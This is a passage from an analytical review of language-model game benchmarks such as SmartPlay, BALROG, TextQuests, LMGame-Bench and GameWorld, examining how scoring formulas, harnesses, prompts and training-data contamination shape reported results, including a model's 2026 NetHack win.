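| Ability | Bandits | Rock-paper-scissors | Hanoi | Messenger | Crafter | Minecraft | GPT-4-0613 |
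|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Following rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Generalisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Understanding the odds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Learning from interactions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
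| Handling mistakes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.70 |

Reasoning and planning have the same weights in every game, so every model gets the same score for both. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4-0613 is slightly worse than the earlier version "on planning and reasoning", but this is one result rather than two. More generally, the nine ability scores are averages of the same six game scores, so at least three of them can be calculated from the others.

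The averaging also removes most of the variation in the game scores. GPT-4-0613's game scores range from 0.26 to 1.00, but eight of its nine ability scores lie between 0.65 and 0.71. The remaining differences largely reflect the weight given to Crafter, the model's worst game. Crafter makes up a third of the weight for learning from interactions and 30% for handling mistakes, the two abilities with the lowest scores, but 15% for understanding the odds, which has the highest score.

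Another problem is that the lowest rating often means that a game does not need the ability at all, yet the game still gets a weight of 1. Bandits, rock-paper-scissors and Hanoi require no spatial reasoning by Wu and colleagues' definition. A model that matched the human reference in those three games and got zero in the other three would score 0.30 for spatial reasoning.

The ratings are also judgements, and other people could reasonably rate the games differently. Hanoi gets a 3 for planning, although its single goal and seven-move solution seem to fit the definition of a 2. Rating it 2 would lower GPT-4-0613's planning score only from 0.70 to 0.68, but the model's planning and reasoning scores would then no longer be the same.

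SmartPlay's scores don't isolate the nine abilities. A poor result in Crafter could come from bad planning, a misread map or a forgotten lesson, but the formula lowers the scores for all nine abilities whatever the cause. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the differences between the games make it possible "to analyze each capability separately", and *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a later study of models watching games, describes the suite as isolating nine capabilities.

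A more convincing way to find a weakness is to change one demand within a game and see whether the score changes. Wong and colleagues did this in Messenger with Mistral-Nemo-12b, a small open model. When they removed the synonyms, so that the model no longer had to match a whale with a fish, it reached the goal in 8% of episodes instead of 7%, so language was evidently not the main obstacle. Extra rewards for moving closer to the message or the goal raised the share of episodes in which the model picked up the message from 7% to 21.5%, but it still rarely delivered the message. Many episodes ended in a collision with an enemy, which suggests a problem with navigation. The nine-ability formula could not have shown whether language or navigation was the problem. Wong and colleagues also use that formula, but with only four of the six games, and in their version three-fifths of the weight for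 spatial reasoning comes from games that don't require it.

### Reciting the solution and playing it

The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had almost certainly seen its solution in training. Wu and colleagues found that all of them could give the solution from the starting position, and some could write out the general recursive rule. Yet most failed to solve the puzzle in play, going wrong after a few moves, when there were disks on all three rods. Wu and colleagues suspect that these mid-game positions rarely appear in training texts, and they take the result as support for their view that games are less vulnerable to contamination than fixed questions.

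It does show that a model can know a published solution without being able to play the game, but contamination may still affect the score. Every episode starts from the same position, so a model could win without planning if it kept its place in the memorised list of seven moves, and GPT-4's scores of 0.83 and 0.90 may owe something to this. The game also has only 27 positions, because each of the three disks can be on any of three rods, and a single page of text could give the best move in every one. If such a page entered the training data, unfamiliar positions would no longer offer any protection. Games with far more positions, or with a new world in each episode, as in Crafter, are harder to memorise in this way.

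The models may also have failed for a reason unrelated to which positions they had seen. Wong and colleagues found the same gap in newer open models, which could recite the seven moves but moved disks back and forth for 30 moves without finishing. Many of the failures were illegal moves. Mistral-Nemo-12b made illegal moves 79% of the time, never solved the puzzle and left an average of 0.2 disks on the goal rod. A random player did better on all three measures. Every prompt includes the manual's rule about larger and smaller disks, so the model did not need to have seen a position before to avoid an illegal move.

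Listing the legal moves in the prompt reduced the share of illegal moves to 56%, but the model still solved only 2% of the puzzles. With two disks instead of three, the same list appeared to raise its success rate from 2% to 44%. The random player's success rate also rose, from 32% to 56%, although a random player cannot use the list. That rise is presumably chance, which is a reason to be cautious about differences between conditions in this experiment. Even at 44%, the model did not clearly outperform random play.

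### TALES and TextQuests

Two text suites from 2025 also test decisions through written observations, as SmartPlay does, but they use longer games and don't convert results into ability scores. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined 122 text adventures from five existing collections into *TALES*. They name four kinds of reasoning that the games require: spatial, deductive, inductive and grounded, where grounded reasoning is the ability to act on currently relevant information. But they report scores by collection and rely on transcripts to discuss individual skills. They also acknowledge that it is hard to assign a failure to one skill. For example, an agent that tries to walk between two unconnected rooms may have planned a bad route or overlooked information in the game's text.

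SmartPlay explains the rules and sometimes adds advice, while TALES tells the model little more than to finish the game with the highest score and to try the "help" command when stuck. To avoid wasting long runs on models that cannot follow instructions, Cui and colleagues use a version of Simon Says as an entrance test. The model gets a list of actions and has to carry them out in order. It needs at least 90% of the points on a 100-step list to go on to the full suite. Scores on this test predicted progress in the harder games well, with a correlation of 0.83.

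The best agents scored between 75% and 100% on the four collections of synthetic games but only 13.4% on Jericho, a set of 54 adventures written by people for entertainment. The 100-step limit explains part of this, since an expert following a walkthrough could collect only 57% of Jericho's points within it. The best agent still got less than a quarter of those points. Cui and colleagues think many of the models had probably seen these games in training, which makes the low scores similar to the Hanoi result.

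*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s, some of which can take a person more than 30 hours. Its harness removes several limits that affect SmartPlay. The model receives the complete history of the game, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, and it can return to any earlier step, much as a human player reloads a saved game. After 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than ten percentage points higher when they could go back than when they could not.

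Phan and colleagues also replaced the games' own scores, which often reward exploration instead of progress through the story, with the largest share of a game's essential checkpoints the agent has reached at any point. They ran each model once with the official hint booklets in the prompt and once without. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 37.8% without hints and finished none of the 25 games. With hints, it averaged 70.0% and finished five. Letting GPT-5 continue to 800 steps without hints added only 3.4 points.

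The comparison with and without hints is more informative than an ability score would be. The hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, though they should have added little if it could already recall and use published solutions. It still failed to finish some games with the hints, so knowing what to do was not its only difficulty. Phan and colleagues found that long histories also caused errors. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then could not get down, although they only had to reverse the directions already in the prompt. In *Zork I*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a shorter account of the same project, adds that all the leading models struggled in the game's maze.

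### No scores for current models

The latest published SmartPlay results appear to be those of Wong and colleagues from May 2025. They cover four of the six games and four open models, the largest being Llama3.3-70B, so they don't show what the best models of that year could do. Readers also can't compare them directly with the 2023 results, because Wong and colleagues raised the limit in Messenger from four steps to ten after finding that four often made the goal unreachable. That finding is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which the human players had a perfect average and GPT-4-0613 averaged 0.8 out of 1, which requires winning at least 80% of the time.

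Their results show that a harness can greatly affect scores even in very small games. Asking Llama3-8B to reflect on its past moves and plan ahead lowered its median bandit score from 40 correct choices to 34, because the model kept trying the worse machine. With the same additions, Llama3.3-70B's average reward in Messenger was the worst possible, −1, in two of three runs and the best possible, 1, in the other.

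No SmartPlay scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to exist. There are small signs of progress on text games in general. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that this model solved a homemade adventure with ten rooms and a rotating-room puzzle. GPT-4 had already come so close to the human reference in SmartPlay's smaller games that there was hardly any room left to improve. Crafter left much more room, and the later suite BALROG uses it again.

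## BALROG and NetHack: partial progress, then a first win

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of six game environments, including Crafter. Some are much easier than Crafter, with errands that take a person a few seconds. The hardest is NetHack, a dungeon game that people can take years to master. All six generate new worlds or puzzles, so an agent is unlikely to meet the same one twice.

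### Six environments, one average

| Environment | What the agent does | Score for an episode | Episodes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | carries out short instructions in a small grid, such as fetching a key | 0 or 100 | 125 (5 tasks, 25 seeds each) |
| TextWorld | searches a house or cooks a meal using typed commands | share of subtasks completed | 60 (3 tasks, 20 seeds each) |
| Baba Is AI | solves puzzles by changing their rules | 0 or 100 | 200 (40 tasks, 5 seeds each) |
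| Crafter | gathers materials, makes tools and survives | share of the 22 achievements | 10 |
| MiniHack | completes small tasks built from parts of NetHack | 0 or 100 | 40 |
| NetHack | plays the whole game | progress measure from 0 to 100 | 5 |

In Baba Is AI, the rules of each puzzle are written on the board in word blocks, and the player changes the rules by pushing the blocks. To solve one puzzle, the agent has to break up the rule "wall is stop", put together the rule "door is win", and walk to the green door. MiniHack includes mazes, fights in corridors, and a quest in which the agent has to find an object to get across a river of lava. In another MiniHack task, Boxoban, the agent has to push four boulders onto four fountains, and it can't move a boulder out of a corner.

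The overall score is the unweighted average of the six environment scores, so NetHack accounts for a sixth of the weight but only about 1% of a model's episodes.

Paglieri and colleagues kept the standard harness simple. The first prompt explains the game and lists the actions. Later prompts add the recent history, up to 16 observations, and the model answers with its next action in words. If the action is invalid, the harness notifies the model and makes a default move. Every model gets the same prompts, which are not tuned to any particular model.

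Researchers can submit a new model or a new way of prompting an existing model to the public leaderboard. New models play in the standard harness by default, while new prompting methods change the harness. Paglieri and colleagues update the leaderboard weekly and mark the entries they have reproduced. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page takes its results directly from the leaderboard.

### Measuring progress in NetHack

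NetHack draws its dungeon in typed characters and generates a new one for every game. The player has to go down to the bottom, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest, carry it back up, and offer it at the altar of the character's god. Players call this ascending. If the character dies, the player has to start over from the beginning.

NetHack keeps a score, which rises when the player kills monsters, identifies objects, eats or collects gold. Paglieri and colleagues rejected it because it is a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. People have won with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, and some experienced players try to win with as few points as possible.

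They based their own measure on a large collection of human games. For each game, they recorded which dungeon levels the player reached, which experience levels the character reached (these rise as the character grows stronger), and whether the player won. They could then estimate how often people who got to a given level went on to win:

progress = 100 × the larger of P(win | dungeon level reached) and P(win | experience level reached)

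If 100 of the 2,000 human games that reached a certain dungeon level ended in a win, reaching that level is worth 5%. If the character's experience level is worth 8%, the agent gets the higher figure, 8%. The first dungeon level and the first experience level count as 0%, and a win counts as 100%.

The percentages are small for most of the game because most people who start NetHack never win. The best single run of 2024, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model averaged 0.48% over five runs, with a standard error (the typical amount the average would vary by chance if the test were repeated) of 0.48. Because the two figures are equal, one run must have scored 2.4% and the other four zero. A score of 2.4% means that about one in 40 people who got that far went on to win.

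That probability doesn't apply to the agent. A person who reaches a deep level has usually built up a character who can survive there, whereas an agent can hurry down the stairs with a weak character and get the same credit just before it dies. The measure also ignores most of the endgame, because an agent that has reached the deepest level earns nothing more for carrying the Amulet back up until it wins the game. The measure works best for comparing agents that die early, as all of them did in 2024.

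### The results of 2024

The table shows three of the strongest models, playing from text alone, with standard errors.

| Environment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 68.0 ± 6.6 | 77.6 ± 3.7 | 73.2 ± 4.0 |
| TextWorld | 42.1 ± 5.4 | 39.3 ± 5.2 | 15.0 ± 4.6 |
| Baba Is AI | 37.5 ± 4.4 | 33.7 ± 3.3 | 40.0 ± 3.4 |
| Crafter | 32.7 ± 3.2 | 33.1 ± 2.3 | 31.2 ± 2.7 |
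| MiniHack | 15.0 ± 5.7 | 10.0 ± 4.7 | 7.5 ± 4.2 |
| NetHack | 0.58 ± 0.52 | 0.37 ± 0.37 | 0.35 ± 0.35 |
| Average | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 32.3 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 1.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, but its 0.3-point lead over GPT-4o was much smaller than either model's standard error, so the two were effectively tied. In MiniHack, Claude won six episodes and GPT-4o won four, a gap of five points. No model solved the boulder puzzles or the lava quest.

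The models didn't all play the same number of episodes. In an environment where every episode scores 0 or 100, the number of episodes n follows from the success rate p and the standard error:

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

This gives 125 episodes for GPT-4o in BabyAI, the number in the protocol, but only 50 for Claude, which is why Claude's error is much larger.

Paglieri and colleagues also watched how the agents played. In a TextWorld game about finding a coin in a 40-room house, agents kept returning to rooms they had already searched and missed whole areas. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. In Crafter, the agents collected wood and made tools but did not learn to build shelters against monsters at night. In MiniHack's corridor fights, they often ended up cornered.

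In NetHack, the best model was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which averaged 1.57% ± 0.40. Paglieri and colleagues tested it only on NetHack because of the cost. Many models scored 0.00 ± 0.00, meaning that all five of their runs scored nothing. A model that makes some progress in one game out of five on average would get the same result about a third of the time, so the zero error does not show that a model never makes progress.

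The averages also include a zero for both Gemini models in TextWorld, which Paglieri and colleagues assigned because Google's interface often flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe and blocked responses. Over the other five environments, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 25.2%, compared with 21.0% over all six.

### What images added

Seven of the models could also read images, so Paglieri and colleagues gave them a second test that added a picture of the current state to the text description. In NetHack and MiniHack, the picture replaced a map in typed characters. The second test excludes TextWorld, which has no pictures, so the published averages for the two tests are not directly comparable. The middle column below therefore shows the text-only average recalculated for the five environments that have both versions.

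| Model | Text only, six environments | Text only, five environments | Text and image, five environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 18.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 17.6 | 14.9 |

Five of the seven models did worse when given the picture along with the text description. GPT-4o lost more than eight points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to gain almost five points in the published averages, but nearly all of that comes from leaving out its zero in TextWorld. Claude's gain remains after the correction, but at about 1.6 standard errors it could be due to chance.

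One possible explanation was that the language models had rarely seen flat, tiled graphics in training. Paglieri and colleagues tested this by redrawing Crafter in three dimensions with Minecraft's models and textures, which are common on the web. Scores did not improve, and Claude's fell from 37.3% to 25.5%, so unfamiliar graphics were evidently not the main problem. Like the Atari results, this suggests that the language models have difficulty using what is on the screen to choose an action.

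### Knowing and doing

Some NetHack games ended through mistakes that looked avoidable, such as eating rotten food or walking up the stairs from the first level, which takes the character out of the dungeon. In a separate conversation, models that made these mistakes could often explain why a player should avoid them. Paglieri and colleagues called this the "knowing-doing gap". To examine it, they used a questionnaire to test whether seven models recognised that a player should avoid certain actions, then checked whether each model avoided those actions in its own games.

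Three of the five questions concern mistakes that every model had a chance to make:

| Mistake | Models that recognised it when asked | Models that made it in play | Models that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaving by the first stairs | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Eating too much | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Rotten food is a clear case of the gap, because all seven models knew it was dangerous and five ate it anyway. The other two rows may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models didn't know enough about the game. When asked, four of the six models that left the dungeon had failed to recognise leaving as a mistake, and both models that overate had failed to recognise overeating as one.

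The questionnaire also made the relevant knowledge easy to recall. A model that reads "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food in NetHack?" can guess that the answer is yes. During play, it has to think of the danger unprompted while also dealing with a map, an inventory and a monster. In that respect, the result is like the one in the Tower of Hanoi, where models could recite a solution but failed to carry it out. Stronger evidence for a gap between knowledge and action comes from agents that died from overeating even though the prompt had warned them against it.

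### Programs that played before

Hand-written programs were the best artificial NetHack players for years. They beat the neural networks in the NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The winner, a hand-written program called AutoAscend, did not beat the game itself. The best entry that learned entirely from data was Chaotic-Dwarven-GPT-5, which is unrelated to OpenAI's later GPT-5. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues still described a hand-written program as the best NetHack agent, while neural networks trained on billions of examples from the game had made very little progress.

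Programs had won NetHack outright before the competition. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count two such wins by 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. A bot called SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers and manipulating them without using up any turns. A patch soon closed that loophole. When language models began to play NetHack, the only programs that had won it were specialised ones.

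### The win of 21 September 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September 2026, won a full game of NetHack later that month. To Kenny's knowledge, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The agent played version 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public NetHack server, as a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver, and won after 37,140 game turns. The server kept its own record of the game, so the evidence for the win does not depend on the agent's account.

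The win came on the agent's third attempt, and the first had come close. Kenny stresses, as do Ryan and colleagues, that a single serious error can ruin a NetHack run, even late in the game. Kenny notes that "knowing what to do and actually doing it are very different things", but Astra evidently managed both for long enough to finish a game.

Most surprisingly, Astra wrote the whole harness itself in September, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Kenny had published an earlier attempt in *Vaguely Aligned* on 30 January 2026, in a post about whether language models could play NetHack yet. For that attempt, Kenny built a harness by hand and tried several models in it, but they struggled. At that point, Kenny was convinced that a win would require a person to craft exactly the right interface and context for the model.

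Astra's harness gave the model the terminal's text with some added structure. The model could send several actions at once, though not by blindly repeating a key, and helper programs handled the tedious parts of play. The harness kept memory in files instead of one long conversation. BALROG's standard harness has no comparable memory, so an agent can lose track of important events from more than 16 observations ago.

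Astra was a newer model than any Kenny could have used in January, and it also had a new harness, so we can't tell from the two attempts what made the difference. Running Astra in the January harness, and the January models in Astra's, would separate the two effects. In a sense, though, the new harness is also evidence about the model, because writing software that makes a hard task manageable is a skill.

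Astra could also consult outside information about the game during the run, including its source code. This is less of an advantage over people than it may seem, since human players use such help too. Ryan and colleagues describe reading the source code as almost a rite of passage for serious players, and Paglieri and colleagues note that people can take years to master the game even with its online wiki. The dungeon was still new, so Astra could not copy a list of moves from a guide. But the win does not show that Astra could have worked out NetHack's rules by playing, or even remembered them from training.

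Keeping notes in files also lowers the cost. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to Paglieri and colleagues, a written record of one human game of NetHack can take more than 700,000 tokens. At the launch price, having the model read such a record once would cost at least $7. A harness that resent the whole record with every action would spend about $7,000 on a thousand actions late in the game, before any discount for repeated text. Short notes and batches of actions avoid most of this expense.

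### Luck, and a search that wins more often

Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software-testing tools, are less impressed by the win. They describe the victories of both bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on "lucky seeds" and roles suited to beginners. Astra played a Valkyrie, one of those roles, so its result is little evidence of how it would do with a weaker character.

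Three attempts are too few to show whether the win was luck. An agent that wins only 1% of its games would win at least once in three attempts about 3% of the time, and one that wins 80% would lose its first two games 4% of the time. The results are compatible with almost any win rate between these two. The near miss on the first attempt makes a very low rate less likely, but a useful estimate would require more games.

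Antithesis's own system finds a way to win on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes, usually in less than two. This is a much more reliable result, but for a different task. The system searches for a winning path through a game with a known seed, so it can discard paths on which the character dies. Astra couldn't undo its moves on the server. The search is more like the Brute, the program that looked for good sequences of actions in repeatable Atari games, than like an agent such as Astra.

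### Why the win is not a BALROG score

| | BALROG's standard NetHack test | Astra's win |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | the same simple one for every model | written by the model for this game |
| Information | the prompt and what the model remembers from training | also outside sources, including the source code |
| Memory | the last 16 observations | files |
| Games | five seeds | three attempts, up to the first win |
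| Result | average progress | one completed game |

Astra's one win in three games would score 100% on BALROG's measure, but that score is not comparable with o1-preview's 1.57% from 2024, which is an average over all its games. A fair comparison would use Astra's average over all three games, including its progress in the two it lost. Even then, the difference would reflect a better harness and more information as well as a better model.

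A BALROG score can show which of two models gets further with the same limited help and, with enough episodes, by how much. A model with a low score might still do much better with a different harness. Astra's win shows that an agent built around a general-purpose model can keep a character alive through tens of thousands of turns and finish the game. That holds however many attempts it took, but a single win gives almost no information about how often the agent would succeed again.

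BALROG's rules allow an agent like Astra's, because researchers can submit a new harness as well as a new model. For a full score, the agent would have to play the required seeds in all six environments, and its losses would count. Winning all five NetHack games would contribute 16.7 points to an average out of 100, and the rest would depend on the other five environments.

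## LMGame-Bench and GameWorld: how the interface changes the score

How hard a game is for a language model depends partly on what the harness shows it and which actions the harness accepts. Mario games appear in four suites from 2025 and 2026, and the task is different in each. In Orak, Mario runs to the right on his own, the harness lists the positions of bricks and enemies, and the model only decides how high he jumps. In LMGame-Bench, the model also decides how many frames an action lasts. GameWorld lets a model press keys or choose from named actions, while VideoGameBench shows it only the screen and accepts button presses. A Mario score from one suite is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's score in another.

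### Switching parts of the harness on and off

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, built a harness with parts that researchers can switch on and off, so that they can measure what each part contributes. An earlier version of the paper, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), gives detailed results for 13 models and three modules:

- The perception module describes the game in text. In the four games played on a grid, it reads the positions straight from the game's program, for example "Box at (2,3)". In the other two, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 describes the screen.
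- The memory module adds recent states and actions, along with a short reflection on what has worked. o3 writes these reflections too.
- The reasoning module lets a model work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

Hu and colleagues call one condition playing without a harness, but it still requires software to send screenshots and carry out moves. The table below therefore labels the two conditions "modules off" and "modules on". It shows averages for the ten models that can read images.

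| Game | What the score counts | Random play | Modules off | Modules on | Best model, off | Best model, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | boxes pushed onto targets | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | o3 | o3 |
| Super Mario Bros. | distance travelled | 987 | 1,408 | 1,697 | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
| Tetris | pieces placed, plus 10 per line | 10.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 | o3 | o3 |
| 2048 | 10 × log₂ of the merged tiles' total | 100.4 | 96.3 | 114.1 | o3 | o1 |
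| Candy Crush | sweets cleared in 50 moves | 116.5 | 91.7 | 309.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
| Ace Attorney | correct actions before five mistakes | 0 | 2.6 | 5.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | o1 and o3 |

With the modules off, models on average scored worse than random play in 2048 and Candy Crush. The modules raised the average score in all six games, and only the gain in Mario could plausibly be due to chance.

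They also changed the rankings. In Candy Crush, o3 rose from fourth to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, while the bottom four models kept their order. In Tetris, o1 rose from joint fifth to second and GPT-4o fell from fourth to eighth. But the original order in Candy Crush meant little, because six of the ten models were within one standard deviation of random play. The new order is uncertain too, since o1 and o3 were so expensive that most of their scores come from a single run.

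The other three models read only text, so they could play only with the modules on. One of them, Grok 3 mini, came second in Sokoban with 5.7 boxes. A text-only model can do well because the perception module describes the board in text.

For six models, Hu and colleagues also tested memory and perception separately in two games:

| Model | Sokoban: off | memory | perception | both | 2048: off | memory | perception | both |
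|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

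In Sokoban, the text description accounted for nearly all of the improvement in o4-mini's and Gemini's scores, and memory alone did not help either model. In 2048, memory greatly helped the three weakest models but did not help Gemini or Claude 3.7.

The 2048 scale is logarithmic, so a ten-point increase means the total doubled. Llama's score rose from 44.6 to 106.0, which corresponds to an increase in its total from 22 to about 1,550. Random play gets about 1,050. A run ends after ten moves in a row that leave the board unchanged, so a model that keeps repeating a blocked move stops almost immediately and can score far below a random player, which soon tries another direction. The memory module probably helped by showing the weak models that their last moves had done nothing. But memory alone only brought them to about the level of random play, and some of the gain may have come from o3's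 reflections.

*lmgame-Bench* presents the modules as a way to separate models more clearly. They did so in Candy Crush, where the range of scores widened from 17–177 to 106–647. In 2048 they narrowed the gap between models, because they raised the weakest models' scores and left the strongest models' scores unchanged.

Better descriptions did not reliably help in Mario. Hu and colleagues give a likely reason in *Lmgame Bench*, a slide presentation of the project. Models could explain that Mario had to jump over a pipe but chose the wrong jump length. They get only one image after each action, and if Mario is in mid-air at that moment, they cannot tell how high he jumped. Slow answers were not the cause, because the game pauses while the models think.

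### Prompts and remembered scripts

Scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Two hand-written prompts for the game 2048 explained the same rules and gave similar advice, such as keeping the highest tile in a corner, but o4-mini's average total was 4,432 with one and 3,680 with the other.

To reduce such differences, Hu and colleagues used DSPy, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and tests each version by its game score. Five models each served as the rewriter, and the team kept the prompt with the best average score across all the tested models. The gap between the two prompts' average scores then shrank from 752 to 469 for o4-mini, from 389 to 142 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 219 to 145 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But each average comes from only three runs, and o4-mini's scores had standard deviations of 700 to 1,100, so both the original gaps and their reduction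 could be due to chance.

LMGame-Bench treats contamination as negligible in its four grid games, which have too many possible positions to memorise, and tests for it in the other two. For Mario, six models had to put the first ten frames of the opening level back in order after they were shuffled. The best model placed about 31% correctly, compared with 9% for random guessing. Models that did better on this test also tended to rank higher in the game. The relationship was not statistically significant, but with only six models, that is weak evidence that memory played no part.

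In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who looks for contradictions in testimony. Fans have published full transcripts of the game. Hu and colleagues asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how similar the results were to the real scripts. Models that reproduced the script more closely tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.77. This suggests that the models were recalling the script as they played, although stronger models might be better at both tasks for other reasons.

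The researchers then replaced names with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the text and required the models to explain their reasoning. Across six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62, although they report that it "disappears". With so few models, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with no relationship, but also with one as strong as before. The changes may well have reduced recall, but the test is too small to show that they removed it. Hu and colleagues also found that the new rankings matched o3's ratings of the models' reasoning, but o3 was one of the models ranked.

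### Does reflection help every model?

The memory module in LMGame-Bench brings in advice from o3. In *Orak*, a suite of 12 commercial video games, the playing model does any reflection and planning itself. *Orak* compares four harnesses, in which the model at each step answers directly, first reflects on its last action, first plans its next subtask, or does both before acting. It tests them on two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, out of 100, in five of the games.

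| Game | Direct answer | Reflection | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Stardew Valley | 34.5 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 81.4 |
| Minecraft | 0.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 50.0 |
| Ace Attorney | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Darkest Dungeon | 93.4 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 91.6 |

GPT-4o's average rank across all 12 games was best with both additions. But the best harness varied from game to game, and in Darkest Dungeon the additions did not help. Some differences also rest on very few episodes. The StarCraft figures are consistent with four games per harness, so reflection alone may have scored poorly by chance.

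Llama-3.2-3B gained little from any of the additions, and the researchers suggest that longer prompts make decisions harder for small models. Much of this result may have a simpler explanation. Llama scored zero in five of the games under every harness, and it is impossible to tell whether planning would improve a model's play in a game where it makes no progress. Two models are also too few to establish that only strong models benefit. In LMGame-Bench's 2048, the weakest models benefited the most, but o3 generated the reflections for them.

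Orak's main ranking of 15 models uses, for each game, the harness that worked best for GPT-4o. Every model plays with that harness, including those it doesn't suit. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 tied on average rank, but GPT-4o's average might have been worse if the researchers had chosen the harnesses for another model.

Screenshots could also lower scores here. In the farming game Stardew Valley, GPT-4o scored 81.4 with only text, 41.9 with text and a screenshot, and zero with only a screenshot. But in the fighting game Street Fighter III, adding the screenshot raised Claude 3.7's score from 16.7 to 33.3.

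### GameWorld: partial progress and completed tasks

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept screenshots as the input and varied the controls instead. Its suite has 170 tasks, five in each of 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a Minecraft clone. Some agents use the keyboard and mouse directly and must give exact screen coordinates to click. Others choose named actions such as "move left", which the harness translates into key presses by a fixed rule. The paper tests 13 models, five of them with both kinds of control, for 18 combinations of model and control.

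The game pauses while the model thinks, and each task allows 100 actions. Since an action usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds, that is only about 20 to 50 seconds of play.

Code added to each game reports its internal state, such as the score, the player's coordinates and the remaining lives. The result therefore doesn't depend on another model's judgement or on software that reads the screen. Each task has a target, and the progress measure is

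progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score), kept between 0 and 1

If the target is ten coins and the agent collects four before dying, its progress is 0.4. It can then restart with its remaining actions, and its progress stays at 0.4 unless a later attempt does better.

| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human who had practised | 77.1% | 82.6% |
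| Human new to the games | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, named actions | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2, named actions | 20.6% | 40.6% |
| Seed 1.8, keyboard and mouse | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 12.4% | 30.6% |

Gemini, the best agent, made about two-thirds as much progress as the human beginner but completed fewer than two-fifths as many tasks. If every completed task counts as full progress, Gemini averaged about 26% progress on the tasks it failed, and the beginner about 20%. The human's lead therefore comes from finishing more tasks, which an average of partial progress makes harder to see. Gemini wasn't necessarily better on the unfinished tasks, because the ones the beginner failed may have been harder. Each human score comes from one computer-science student, so the exact gaps between people and agents are uncertain.

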